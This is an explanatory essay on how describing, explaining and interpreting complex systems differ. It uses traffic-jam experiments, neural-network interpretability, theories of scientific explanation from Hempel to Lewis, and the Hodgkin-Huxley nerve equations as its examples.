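# Explanation and description in the study of complex systems when the interpreter is part of the account

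## What does it mean to describe, explain or interpret a complex system?

A complex system is an open system of many parts whose interactions produce behaviour that no single part has. Common examples are brains, markets, ant colonies and traffic. A description of such a system is an account of what it is like or what it does, while an explanation is an account of why or how something in it happens. Philosophers of science disagree about how different the two are. The study of complex systems adds a disagreement about the person giving the account, who has chosen what to ask and where the system's edges lie, and may also live inside the system. Both disagreements now extend to artificial neural networks, because engineers can read every number inside a network but often cannot tell why it behaves as it does.

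The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses a bird guidebook as its example of mere description. A guidebook can accurately describe how a species looks without explaining why it develops or behaves as it does. Theorists of explanation broadly agree that a set of claims can be true and well supported yet explain nothing, but they disagree about what is missing. They are concerned with why single events or regular patterns occur, and they set aside many everyday uses of "explain", such as explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie.

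The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim introduced the terms explanandum and explanans in 1948. The explanandum is what someone wants explained, and the explanans is what someone offers to explain it. If the police say that a car crashed because the driver was speeding on an icy road, the crash is the explanandum, and the speed and the ice are the explanans. Hempel and Oppenheim defined the explanandum as a sentence describing the phenomenon, so on their view an explanation includes a description.

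### One traffic jam, several accounts

Suppose that cars on one stretch of motorway slow to a crawl on most weekday mornings. Engineers can begin by mapping the speeds. In *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024) used camera recordings of 6.75 km of an American freeway over 47 hours to plot traffic speed by time and position. Jams show up on such a map as diagonal bands, because a patch of slow traffic travels against the flow, in these recordings mostly at 10 to 13 miles per hour. Some bands split and others merge. Such a map describes the traffic in detail, but it doesn't explain why the bands appear. Ji and colleagues judge that researchers still have too little data to reason statistically about how the waves arise.

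A prediction is a statement of what will happen. Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, trained a neural network on 2019 records from 498 sensors on England's trunk roads. The network used the previous six hours of traffic to forecast speed and volume for the next half-hour, and its speed forecasts were off by about 1.55 miles per hour on average. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve because speeds vary little for most of the day. Even so, a road operator could act on the forecasts every morning without anyone knowing why traffic jams form.

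Researchers needed an experiment to explain why traffic jams form. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports one from December 2009, in which students drove identical cars around a flat ring inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. The ring was 314 m around and had no junctions or obstructions. The researchers asked the students to drive safely at a target speed of 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly in a session with 25 cars, but jams appeared in the sessions with 28 or more. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars drifted backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h, much as clusters do on real expressways.

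They explain the jam by the density of cars. Above a critical number of cars per metre, which they put between 0.08 and 0.09 for this ring, evenly spaced flow is unstable. When one driver slows slightly, the driver behind has to slow too, and if the cars are close together, the disturbance grows as it passes down the line. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards although every car moves forwards. Unlike the map or the forecast, this account also gives a road authority something to change, since it could reduce the number of cars per kilometre or lengthen the gaps between them.

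Density explains the jams only for people who drive in a certain way. On the first day of the experiment, speeds did not become more uneven as cars were added, even with 40 cars on the ring. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extremely cautious driving and left that day's main sessions out of the rest of their analysis. The experiment established that a jam can form without an obstruction, but it did not establish that any particular morning's jam formed that way. Lane changes and fixed bottlenecks also set off waves on real roads.

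Interpretation means assigning meaning or function to a system's parts, states or behaviour. A driver who takes a traffic jam as the sign of a crash ahead is interpreting it. Resnick, in *Beyond the Centralized Mindset*, observed about a dozen high-school students who built simulations of this kind of system. Two of them programmed a one-lane road on which each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up. The pair expected the cars to spread out evenly, but a jam formed. Most of the students believed that a jam needs a "seed" from outside, such as an accident or a broken bridge. The group was too small to show how common this belief is, but it shows how readily people assign a meaning to a pattern before they know its cause. Wilensky and Resnick (1999) report that students could not see how a jam could move backwards while its cars moved forwards, because they confused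 the level of the car with the level of the jam.

An interpretation may include an explanation, which may be wrong. For example, a driver in a traffic jam may believe that a crash caused it. An interpretation can also give something a meaning without proposing a cause, as when a commuter sees the morning queue as a drawback they accept in order to live near a city.

Understanding differs from all of these because it is a state of a person, while an explanation can exist in a journal that nobody reads. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that understanding requires a person to grasp a correct explanation, not just possess it. Strevens treats grasping as, roughly, the ability to recognise the properties the explanation mentions when one meets them. Someone who could recite the critical density but could not tell dense traffic from sparse would have the explanation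 without the understanding. Experience is not enough for understanding either. Resnick points out that people take part in traffic jams without much understanding of the interactions that cause them.

### Complicated and complex

*Modesty is a Virtue*, a tribute to the South African philosopher Paul Cilliers in Theory, Culture & Society, quotes a remark he liked to make: "a jumbo jet is complicated but a mayonnaise is complex". A jet has an enormous number of parts, but it is complicated in Cilliers's terms because engineers designed each part for a job and can describe exactly how they fit together. Traffic on the ring in Nagoya had only a few dozen parts, all the same model of car, but it is closer to the mayonnaise. Each driver responded to the car in front, and on a ring the effects eventually came back to the same driver, which is feedback. The response was also nonlinear, meaning that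 effects were out of proportion to their causes. A few extra cars were enough to turn smooth flow into a jam. A real motorway is also open, since cars and weather come in from outside.

Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in *What is a complex system?*, reviewed attempts to characterise complex systems and found no concise definition that all disciplines accept. In a later book with the same title, Ladyman and Wiesner listed ten features associated with complex systems, including feedback, nonlinearity, self-organisation, robustness and memory. They concluded that complex systems form a natural kind, meaning that the division between complex and other systems exists in nature whether or not anyone draws it. In a review of the book, also titled *What Is a Complex System?*, Kinney doubts that they showed this and raises the possibility that a complex system is, in practice, whatever complexity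 researchers find interesting enough to study. If so, whether a system is called complex already depends on the interpreter.

Cilliers and several later writers treated complicated and complex systems as two different types, the first closed to their surroundings and the second open. Van der Merwe (2023), in *Collapsing the Complicated/Complex Distinction*, argues instead that systems are complex by degrees. One of Cilliers's examples of a merely complicated system was the car, but a car rusts, its tyres wear down, and it exchanges heat and chemicals with its surroundings in ways that nobody could predict in detail. This is a good argument against a sharp boundary. But rust rarely prevents a mechanic from explaining how the brakes work, so the argument is weaker against the practical difference between the two, which van der Merwe keeps.

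### What is inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that consists of many small arithmetic units, called neurons, usually arranged in layers. A typical neuron takes in numbers (x₁, x₂ and so on) from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

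The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) set how much each incoming number counts. In most networks they stay fixed after training. The neurons' outputs are called the network's activations, and these change with every input.

The weights usually start as random numbers, and a program adjusts them during training. The network makes a prediction, and the program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For the English traffic forecasts, the error was the squared difference between the predicted and measured values. Li and colleagues had 12,252 training examples, each with six hours of traffic as input and the following half-hour as the target. They ran a little under 770 rounds of adjustment.

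The parts carry no labels because of this procedure. Training changes the weights in whatever way lowers the error, and nobody has to decide what a given neuron should stand for. Inside the traffic network, a list of 32 numbers represents the state of each road segment. An engineer can print all 32 at any moment, but finding out what the seventeenth represents, if it represents any one thing, takes research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of such research, describe a further difficulty called polysemanticity, in which a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things because the network has more to encode than it has neurons. A dictionary that gave each neuron only one meaning would therefore be wrong for many of them.

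We can know what a part of a system does without knowing how much it matters. Li and colleagues built into their network a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each sensor's updated state comes from neighbouring sensors. The gate's values rose with the traffic at a sensor, so it clearly tracked something real. The researchers then removed the two layers that pass information between neighbours, separately and together, and retrained the network each time. With both layers removed, the average error for half-hourly traffic volume rose from 124 to 128 vehicles per hour, but with only one removed it fell to about 118. They trained each version only once, and the full network did best with a differently shaped gate, so these small differences deserve little weight. But each layer could largely replace the other, which nobody could have learned from the gate's values alone.

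Mechanistic interpretability research looks for the computations that produce a trained network's behaviour and tries to restate them as algorithms people can follow. Researchers search for features, which are meaningful properties that the network encodes, such as a curve in an image, and for circuits, which are the connected parts that carry out a particular task. The name can mislead readers from philosophy, because the field offers explanations as well as interpretations. Calling a neuron a curve detector is interpretation in the sense used above, since it assigns the neuron a function, while saying how a circuit produces the network's answer is explanation.

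Whether such a network is complex or merely complicated depends on the criterion used. Cilliers classed computers as complicated, and a trained network working on a single input can be described exactly by listing all its weights and activations. That list is far too long and too poorly labelled for anyone to understand the network by reading it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, however, describe the field as treating networks as complex systems made of many mechanisms, by analogy with the brain.

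### Three ways to be inseparable from an interpretation

Cilliers writes in *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely*, "We are simultaneously in the world and reflecting on the world." Many writers on complexity agree that interpreters cannot step outside their interpretations. This claim can mean at least three things, which people often confuse.

The interpreter selects the question and the framework, meaning the boundaries, concepts and level of detail. Ji and colleagues, for example, defined a traffic wave as a region where traffic moves below a chosen critical speed. With a critical speed of 5 miles per hour, the fronts and tails of the waves in one lane differed in speed by about 0.1 miles per hour. With a critical speed of 30, the fronts moved about 1.6 miles per hour faster than the tails, so the waves appear to spread much more quickly, even though the cars' movements were the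 same. The result is still not arbitrary, because the recordings determine it once someone has chosen the critical speed.

Another is valuation, where the interpreter's values affect what the interpreter accepts. Two officials who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether the Nagoya experiment is good enough evidence for lower speed limits on busy mornings. One who mainly fears wasting public money may ask for more trials, while one who mainly fears collisions may accept the result as it stands.

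The third is participation, where the interpreter takes part in the system. A driver who concludes there must be a crash ahead and brakes early adds to the traffic jam they were interpreting.

Each of these can hold without the others. The analysts of the freeway recordings selected a critical speed, but the traffic had already passed, so their choice could not affect it. The official may have taken the question and its terms from someone else, and may never drive on the road. A driver who believes a radio report chose neither the question nor the terms, and may have no stake in whether the report is true, but the driver's braking still changes the traffic. Cilliers holds that nobody can know a complex system without leaving most of it out. If that is right, every account depends on someone's selection, though that person need not be the one whose values or actions are at issue.

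All three affect both descriptions and explanations, so none of them settles whether an explanation conveys more than a description. Ji and colleagues' choice of a critical speed shaped a description, and Tadaki and colleagues shaped an explanation by a comparable choice when they varied the number of cars and treated the drivers' habits as background. An official can demand stronger evidence for a speed map as easily as for a theory of jams. Drivers who see a live map of the speeds ahead may leave the motorway, and so change the map, even if nobody has told them what caused the jam.

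## Does explaining a thing say more than describing it?

Several physicists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries thought that science only describes, and that explanation therefore adds nothing to description. The German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff wrote in an 1876 textbook that the task of mechanics is to describe the motions that occur in nature completely and in the simplest way, not to find their causes. He did not argue for this view, and Videira, in *Kirchhoff e os fundamentos da mecânica*, suggests that he wanted to avoid debates with philosophers, especially idealists and followers of Hegel.

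The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, in *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, a lecture from 1882, did give reasons. People have limited minds and are a small part of the world they study, so they have to be economical. Someone could record how bodies fall in a long table, with the distance fallen after each fraction of a second. Galileo's law replaces the table with one line:

distance = ½ × g × time²

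Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Anyone who knows the formula can work out any row of the table, such as 4.9 m after one second or 19.6 m after two. Mach thought all natural laws are condensed descriptions of this kind. A law even contains less than the facts it covers, because it keeps only the aspect that matters to us.

Mach thought that cause and effect are features of an event that stand out and help us reproduce it in thought, and that we stop attending to them once the event is familiar. For him, "Why?" is a good question when something seems to contradict what we know, as when a physicist adds light to light and gets darkness. Once physicists recognise that light is periodic, so that two beams can cancel each other, the contradiction disappears and there is nothing left to ask. Mach concluded that the grandest principles of physics do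 not differ in kind from the descriptions of a natural historian.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* quotes his definition of explaining as stripping reality of the appearances that cover it "like a veil". Duhem held that experiments show only appearances, and that whether there is a reality behind them, and what it is like, are questions for metaphysics. In a passage that AZ Quotes reproduces, he infers that a physics that aimed to explain would not be an independent science. He thought a physical theory should instead be a system of mathematical propositions that represents a set of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible.

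Liston (2017), in *Duhem*, describes how Duhem also used the history of physics to argue for theories that classify phenomena and against theories that explain them. The history of heat shows why this view was attractive. In the eighteenth century Joseph Black thought of heat as a substance that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. This idea helped him discover that different materials need different amounts of heat to warm up by one degree, but it later kept physicists from seeing why it mattered that friction produces heat. They eventually gave up the idea that heat is a substance but kept Black's rule for what happens when hot and cold bodies meet.

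These arguments are not equally good. An encyclopedia article, *Duhem, Pierre Maurice Marie*, objects that Duhem starts from a "dogmatic and unsupported presupposition" about what explanation is. Someone who says the ground is wet because it rained has answered a why-question without claiming to reveal a reality hidden behind appearances. The history of heat shows that explanations can be wrong, which is a reason to be cautious but not to stop looking for them.

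Mach's argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a special definition of explanation. But he says that Galileo's law lets us reproduce "all possible motions of falling bodies". A table of past falls covers only those that someone recorded, while the law also covers falls that never happened, so it is a description only in a loose sense.

### Explanation as an argument from laws

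Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that science goes beyond description by answering the question "why?" as well as the question "what?". Unlike Duhem, they did not think that this required any appeal to a reality beyond experience. On their account, an explanation is an argument. Its premises are general laws and statements of particular conditions, and its conclusion describes the thing to be explained. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, because the conclusion follows by deduction and "nomological" means, roughly, lawful. It has this form:

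C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
————————————
E (a description of what happened)

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury first drops and then rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are those by which glass and mercury expand when heated, along with a statement that glass conducts heat poorly. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room inside, so the surface of the mercury falls. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands considerably more than the glass did, and its surface rises. Anyone who accepts these conditions and laws has to accept that the mercury will drop and then rise.

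Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

- The conclusion must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must actually need them.
- It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by experiment or observation.
- The premises must be true.

They considered replacing the last condition with a demand for strong evidence. But then an explanation could be correct for years and stop being correct when new evidence turned up. They thought it more natural to conclude that such an explanation had never been correct, even though people once had good reason to believe it.

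The same argument is a prediction if someone gives it before the event. Hempel and Oppenheim also claimed that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, a tyre bursting at high speed does not fully explain why a car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from those facts alone.

The traffic jam on the ring in Nagoya almost fits the model. The ring held more cars per metre than the critical density, so if evenly spaced traffic always broke down above that density, we could deduce that this traffic would break down. But such traffic doesn't always break down, as the very cautious drivers on the first day showed. Many generalisations outside physics have exceptions too. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell, but some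 genes are exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers conclude from such cases that explanations do not need laws, while others conclude that laws can have exceptions.

Every line in a deductive-nomological argument describes either a particular fact or a general regularity. Someone who shares Mach's suspicion of causes can therefore accept this model of explanation. On this model, an explanation only arranges descriptions so that they give people a reason to expect the event. Two famous counterexamples suggest that explanation requires more than this.

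### The flagpole and the pills

A vertical flagpole 10 m tall stands on level ground, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle:

height of pole = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun)

The tangent of 30 degrees is about 0.577, so the shadow is 10 ÷ 0.577 = 17.3 m long. This calculation explains the shadow's length. But someone who measured the shadow first could use the same equation to calculate the flagpole's height as 17.3 × 0.577 = 10 m. The reversed calculation also reaches a true conclusion from true premises, using a law it needs, so it meets all four conditions. Yet the shadow's length does not explain the flagpole's height, which depends on the reasons of whoever put it up.

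The reversed calculation is still a good way to measure a flagpole. It gives a reason to believe that the pole is 10 m tall, but it does not explain why the pole is that tall. The deductive-nomological model cannot distinguish a reason for belief from an explanation here, because the pole's height and the shadow's length each give a reason to expect the other. The same problem arises with a barometer. A rapid fall in its reading gives people good reason to expect a storm, but it does not explain the storm.

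The other counterexample comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A man takes birth-control pills regularly. No man who takes birth-control pills regularly becomes pregnant, so this man does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are irrelevant because he could not become pregnant anyway.

The argument obeys the rule against unnecessary premises. It needs the premise about the pills because its generalisation covers only men who take them. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, points out that anyone can make an irrelevant premise indispensable by citing a weak law and leaving out a stronger one. Here the stronger law is that no such man becomes pregnant, whatever pills he takes.

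Hempel replied that these problems are pragmatic, meaning that they concern how useful an explanation is to someone, not whether it is an explanation. Bas van Fraassen, who makes explanation depend on the context of the question, also treats them as pragmatic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hempel's reply perfectly cogent but adds that almost everyone who has tried to improve on the model has accepted the counterexamples. They were probably right to accept them, because usefulness does not determine which of the two calculations explains its result. A surveyor may have far more use for a flagpole's height than for the length of its shadow, but the shadow still does not explain the height.

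### Repairing the model without causes

Philip Kitcher tried to deal with such cases without assuming anything about causes. Michael Friedman had proposed in 1974 that to explain phenomena is to unify them, but his way of making this precise had technical faults. In Kitcher's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, scientists explain by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, used repeatedly. The fewer the patterns and the more conclusions they yield, the better. The patterns must also strictly limit which arguments fit them. A derivation counts as an explanation if its pattern belongs to the set that best unifies what scientists believe.

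Scientists already derive the sizes of things such as flagpoles, mountains, stars and organisms from how those things originated and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give them no new conclusions. They would lose some conclusions if they replaced the first pattern with it, because many things do not cast shadows that reveal their size. Kitcher therefore excludes the shadow pattern. He excludes irrelevant premises on similar grounds, since they make an explanation less unifying. A rule about men who take pills, for example, covers fewer cases than a rule about men in general.

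Kitcher's view of explanation is close to Mach's economy of thought. Kitcher writes that science teaches us to "reduce the number of facts we have to accept as ultimate". Mach had said that a field is explained once we find the same few elements everywhere in it. The two also agree that causes are secondary. For Kitcher, judgements about causes come from our attempts to unify what we know, and there is no separate causal order that an explanation has to capture.

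Kitcher's unification account has difficulty explaining why explanation runs in one direction. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' positions next year from their positions and velocities now, or their positions now from their positions and velocities next year. Barnes argued in 1992 that the two sets of derivations must be equally unified, because they use the same laws and the same kinds of premises. Yet we ordinarily think that the present state of the planets explains their future state, and not the other way round. Kitcher cannot reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction and that our ordinary judgement is a prejudice, because he set out to show that unification produces our ordinary judgements about causes. His treatment of the flagpole works only because shadows happen to be a poor guide to the sizes of most things.

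### Bringing causes back

Salmon drew the opposite lesson and put causes at the centre of explanation. He came to think that a being who knew every law and every initial condition could predict everything but would still lack scientific understanding, because it would not know which factors were relevant or the direction of causation.

His first attempt relied on probabilities. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if it changes the probability of that outcome:

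P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The pills change the probability of pregnancy among women but not among men, for whom it is zero either way. Statistical relevance therefore solves the problem of the pills, but it cannot solve that of the flagpole, because it is symmetric. If learning the height of a pole changes the probability that its shadow has a certain length, then learning the length of the shadow changes the probability that the pole has a certain height. Probabilities can also fail to distinguish a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, from a case in which B causes both A and C.

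In 1984 Salmon turned to physical processes, defining a causal process as one that can carry a mark. If someone scuffs a baseball, the scuff travels with the ball. If someone changes the shape of a moving shadow at one point, the change does not travel with the shadow unless the person keeps intervening. On this account, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it and the interactions between them. Sunlight reaches the pole, the pole blocks some of it, and the rest lights the ground around the shadow. No process runs from the shadow back to the pole to determine the pole's height.

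Salmon's causal account of explanation has trouble with the case of a man who takes birth control pills. When he swallows one, it dissolves and its ingredients enter his bloodstream. These are causal processes, just as they are in a woman, but they don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that nothing in Salmon's account identifies which features of a process matter to the outcome. A billiard cue, for instance, gives a ball both momentum and a chalk mark, and the ball carries both into a collision, but only the momentum explains where the balls go next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and suggested that explanations need both causal processes and statistical relevance, but he did not develop the suggestion in any detail.

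James Woodward defines relevance by what would happen if something changed. Skow's encyclopedia article *Causal explanation* describes this theory as more demanding than most. The theory requires a causal explanation to answer at least some counterfactual questions, about how things would have turned out if something had been different. The relevant changes are interventions, in which someone changes one part of a system from outside and sees what else changes.

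Cutting the flagpole down to 5 m shortens the shadow to 8.7 m, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end leaves the pole 10 m tall. If the man stops taking the pills, he still does not become pregnant. The same test, whether changing one thing would change the other, therefore gives the right answer in both cases. It also works for generalisations that have exceptions, such as the one about crowded roads. The density of cars explains the jam in Nagoya if fewer cars would have prevented it, given the way those students drove.

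Skow describes a case in which this theory seems too demanding. Someone breaks a window with a bat. Unknown to anyone else, accomplices are waiting nearby to break it at the same moment and in the same way if the plan goes wrong. The window broke because the bat hit it. But it would have broken the same way without the swing, so this explanation does not answer any question about how things would have been different. One could correctly reply that the swing would make a difference if the accomplices were absent, but someone can know that the bat broke the window without knowing anything about the accomplices.

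The example is contrived, but the problem is common in complex systems, many of which are robust because one part can take over when another fails. An experimenter who removes a working part from such a system and sees no change could easily conclude that the part did nothing. Even so, Woodward's theory handles the flagpole and the pills better than the other theories do, and it has difficulty only where there are backups.

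### Explanation as information about causes

Lewis offers a simpler thesis, that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal ..." The causal history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner. It also includes the causes of each of those, and their causes in turn, back at least to the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could give all of it. Lewis therefore rejects the idea that a complete deductive-nomological argument is the ideal size for an explanation. In his view, people have more or less explanatory information, and the part they want depends on what they are trying to find out.

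Lewis also lists ways in which an explanation can be unsatisfactory. For example, it may be false, contain too little information, or concern a part of the history that the listener does not care about. He then remarks that the whole list would apply equally well to information about Melbourne's rail and tram network. This suggests that explaining an event is like giving someone part of a tram map. A tram map is a description, so on this view an explanation is only a description of causes.

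Much of this view is right. The explanation of the shadow mentions the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the path of the light, all of which could appear in a description. The view also resolves the flagpole and pill puzzles, since the shadow does not cause the pole's height and the pills are not why the man did not become pregnant.

But this answer conflicts with Mach's version of the view that science only describes. Mach thought that the dependence of one feature of an event on another exists only in the mind, whereas a causal history consists of events that really depend on one another. Lewis understands this dependence counterfactually, so the crash depends on the ice if, without the ice, a crash would not have happened or would have been much less probable. Someone who agrees that scientists describe facts of this kind therefore accepts that dependence exists outside the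 mind, which Mach denied.

There is also some doubt about whether all information about causes explains something. Skow notes that, by Lewis's definition, a statement gives information about an event's causes if it rules out at least one complete hypothesis about what they were. "The window broke because there are no ghosts" passes this test, since it rules out every hypothesis on which a ghost helped to break the window. Perhaps it sounds false only because everyone already knows that there are no ghosts, but Skow's other example can't be defended in this way. Suppose that radioactive decay has no cause. Then "this radium atom decayed because its decay was uncaused" would be informative and, by Lewis's definition, an explanation, although the lack of a cause seems to be a reason to think that the decay has no explanation.

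Lewis accepts that negative information can explain. One of his examples is a star that stops collapsing because any denser state would violate a law of physics. Nothing pushed back against the collapse, so the explanation is the information that nothing caused it to stop. This example is more convincing than the radium atom, but perhaps for a reason Lewis does not give. We learn from the law why the star stopped at that density and not a greater one, but learning that the atom's decay was uncaused does not tell us why it happened when it did.

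Some explanations do not seem to be about causes. Skow mentions a parent who fails to share 23 strawberries evenly among three children. The parent fails because 23 is not divisible by three, which is a fact of arithmetic and not part of any causal history. This fact also shows what would have made a difference, since with 24 strawberries each child could have had eight. Lewis might answer that the arithmetic explains a general fact about 23 strawberries and not a particular event, but the parent's failure on a particular afternoon looks like an event.

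### When a description explains

The deflationary answer is right that an explanation can consist entirely of descriptive statements, but wrong that explanations differ from other descriptions only in subject matter. Explanations also support counterfactuals, which most other descriptions do not, and they answer a why-question that someone has asked or could ask.

A description can be complete and still support few counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a gas that expands into a larger container at a constant temperature. A record of the path of every molecule, of which there might be 6 × 10²³, would not show that the molecules could have taken a vast number of other paths and ended up at the same pressure. It also would not show what the pressure would have been in a container of another size. The gas law supplies this information without mentioning molecules,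 because it implies that the pressure halves whenever the volume doubles at a constant temperature. The map of stop-and-go waves on the American freeway has the same limitation as the molecular record. It shows where the traffic slowed down, but not whether it would have slowed down with fewer cars.

The counterfactuals have to run in the right direction. In one sense, if the shadow had been 8.7 m long, the pole would have been 5 m tall. This reasons back from an effect to what its cause must have been, and Lewis excludes such "backtracking" from causal dependence. Woodward gets the same result by asking what would happen if someone changed the shadow itself. A description can also support some counterfactuals without explaining the behaviour it describes. A birdwatcher who reads in a guidebook that a species flies off if anyone comes within ten metres learns what would happen, but not why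 the birds are so nervous.

Whether a statement explains or only describes depends on whether it answers a why-question. "The pole is 10 m tall" is a description in a council's inventory of flagpoles, and part of an explanation when someone asks why the pole's shadow is as long as it is. The exact question matters too. Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and answers that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy was also among the causes of his visit, but it would equally have been among the causes of a visit to Oxford, so it does not answer the question. It would be a reasonable answer to someone who asked why he travelled at all. The causal history is the same in both cases, and the question only determines which part of it is relevant.

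The same distinction helps with chance events. If an atom has an even chance of decaying within a certain period and does decay, Lewis thinks a physicist can explain the decay by describing its causal history, including whatever gave the atom that chance. But the physicist cannot explain why the atom decayed rather than not, because the history would have been the same if it had survived.

None of this amounts to a strict definition. A blow from a bat can explain a broken window even if the window would have broken without it, so an explanation need not show what would have made a difference. It can also be unclear whether a successful set of equations explains anything. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations reproduce the electrical impulses of nerve cells very accurately, but philosophers still disagree about whether they explain them.

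## When does a model that fits the data also explain them?

Nerve cells send signals along thin fibres called axons. In each signal, called an action potential, the voltage across the axon's membrane rises sharply and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. The Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley found equations that reproduce the action potential, work that earned them a Nobel Prize in 1963. The equations are a good test case for theories of explanation because Hodgkin and Huxley knew in detail how the membrane's electrical properties change with voltage, but not what the membrane consisted of or even how thick it was.

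### The squid experiments

Hodgkin and Huxley worked on the giant axon of the squid. One axon they measured was almost half a millimetre across, wide enough for an electrode to fit inside. Huxley (2002) recalls that the inside was at about −45 millivolts relative to the outside at rest and reached about +40 millivolts at the peak of an impulse. The two men reported this reversal in a short letter to *Nature* without explaining it.

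During an ordinary impulse, the voltage changes the membrane, and the changed membrane then alters the voltage. This feedback makes it hard to tell what depends on what. Hodgkin and Huxley broke the loop with a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the voltage at a level the experimenter chooses and measures how much current that takes. They also measured currents in sea water with choline in place of sodium, which helped them separate the current carried by sodium ions from that carried by potassium ions. When they suddenly raised the voltage inside the axon, its conductance to sodium (how easily sodium current flows) rose quickly and then fell, while its conductance to potassium rose more slowly and stayed high.

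Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, treated the membrane as an electrical circuit with four branches, whose currents add up:

I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴ (V − VK) + gNa m³h (V − VNa) + gl (V − Vl)

- I is the total current through one square centimetre of membrane.
- V is the difference between the voltage and its resting value, and dV/dt is how fast it is changing.
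- C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, so C dV/dt is the current that charges or discharges the membrane.
- gK and gNa are the largest conductances the membrane can have to potassium and sodium. The constant gl is a small "leak" conductance to other ions.
- VK, VNa and Vl are the voltages at which the potassium, sodium and leak currents would stop. The further V is from one of these values, the harder the voltage drives the corresponding ions across.
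- n, m and h are gating variables, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment. Potassium conductance depends on n. Sodium conductance rises with m and shuts off as h falls.

Each gating variable has an equation of its own. The one for n is:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here α and β are rates that depend only on the voltage. If the voltage stays constant, n settles at α/(α + β). At rest, α is about 0.058 per millisecond and β is 0.125, so n is about 0.32. If a clamp holds the voltage 32 mV above rest, α rises to about 0.247 and β falls to about 0.084, so n climbs over several milliseconds to about 0.75. With gK at 36 millisiemens per square centimetre, the potassium conductance changes as follows:

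at rest: 36 × 0.32⁴ ≈ 0.4
after the change: 36 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 11.4

Because the conductance depends on the fourth power of the gating variable n, it rises about thirtyfold when n slightly more than doubles. The fourth power also delays the rise. When n is halfway between its old and new values, the conductance has made less than a quarter of its rise. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it roughly reproduced the slow start they had recorded. They noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

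Together, these equations produce an impulse. A small shock raises the voltage, which raises m and lets sodium in. The sodium raises the voltage further, which raises m again. Then h falls and shuts off the sodium current, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down.

Hodgkin and Huxley took all their constants from clamped axons and then calculated what an unclamped axon would do, without adjusting anything to improve the result. To calculate how fast an impulse travels, they had to guess speeds until they found one at which the calculated voltage returned to rest after the impulse instead of running off towards infinity. They got 18.8 metres per second for a fibre in which they had measured 21.2. They also calculated that an axon should fire when an experimenter switches off a current that has been holding it below its resting voltage, as real axons often do.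 Their main unexplained failure was that the calculated exchange of potassium ions in each impulse was too large.

### What Hodgkin and Huxley denied

Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to take this success as evidence that their equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the conductances change over time. They wrote that equations of a very different form could no doubt have fitted the clamp data equally well, and would probably have predicted the impulse just as well. They were right, because the gating variables affect the impulse only through the conductances. Any other formulas that gave the same conductances would give the same impulse, so predicting the impulse correctly cannot show which formulas describe what is happening in the membrane.

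Hodgkin and Huxley had a physical picture in mind. Potassium might cross the membrane only where four charged particles have moved into a certain position. If n is the chance that any one particle is there, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. Similarly, m³h could be the chance that three activating particles are in place and a fourth, blocking particle is not. But they wrote that this interpretation was unlikely to be correct.

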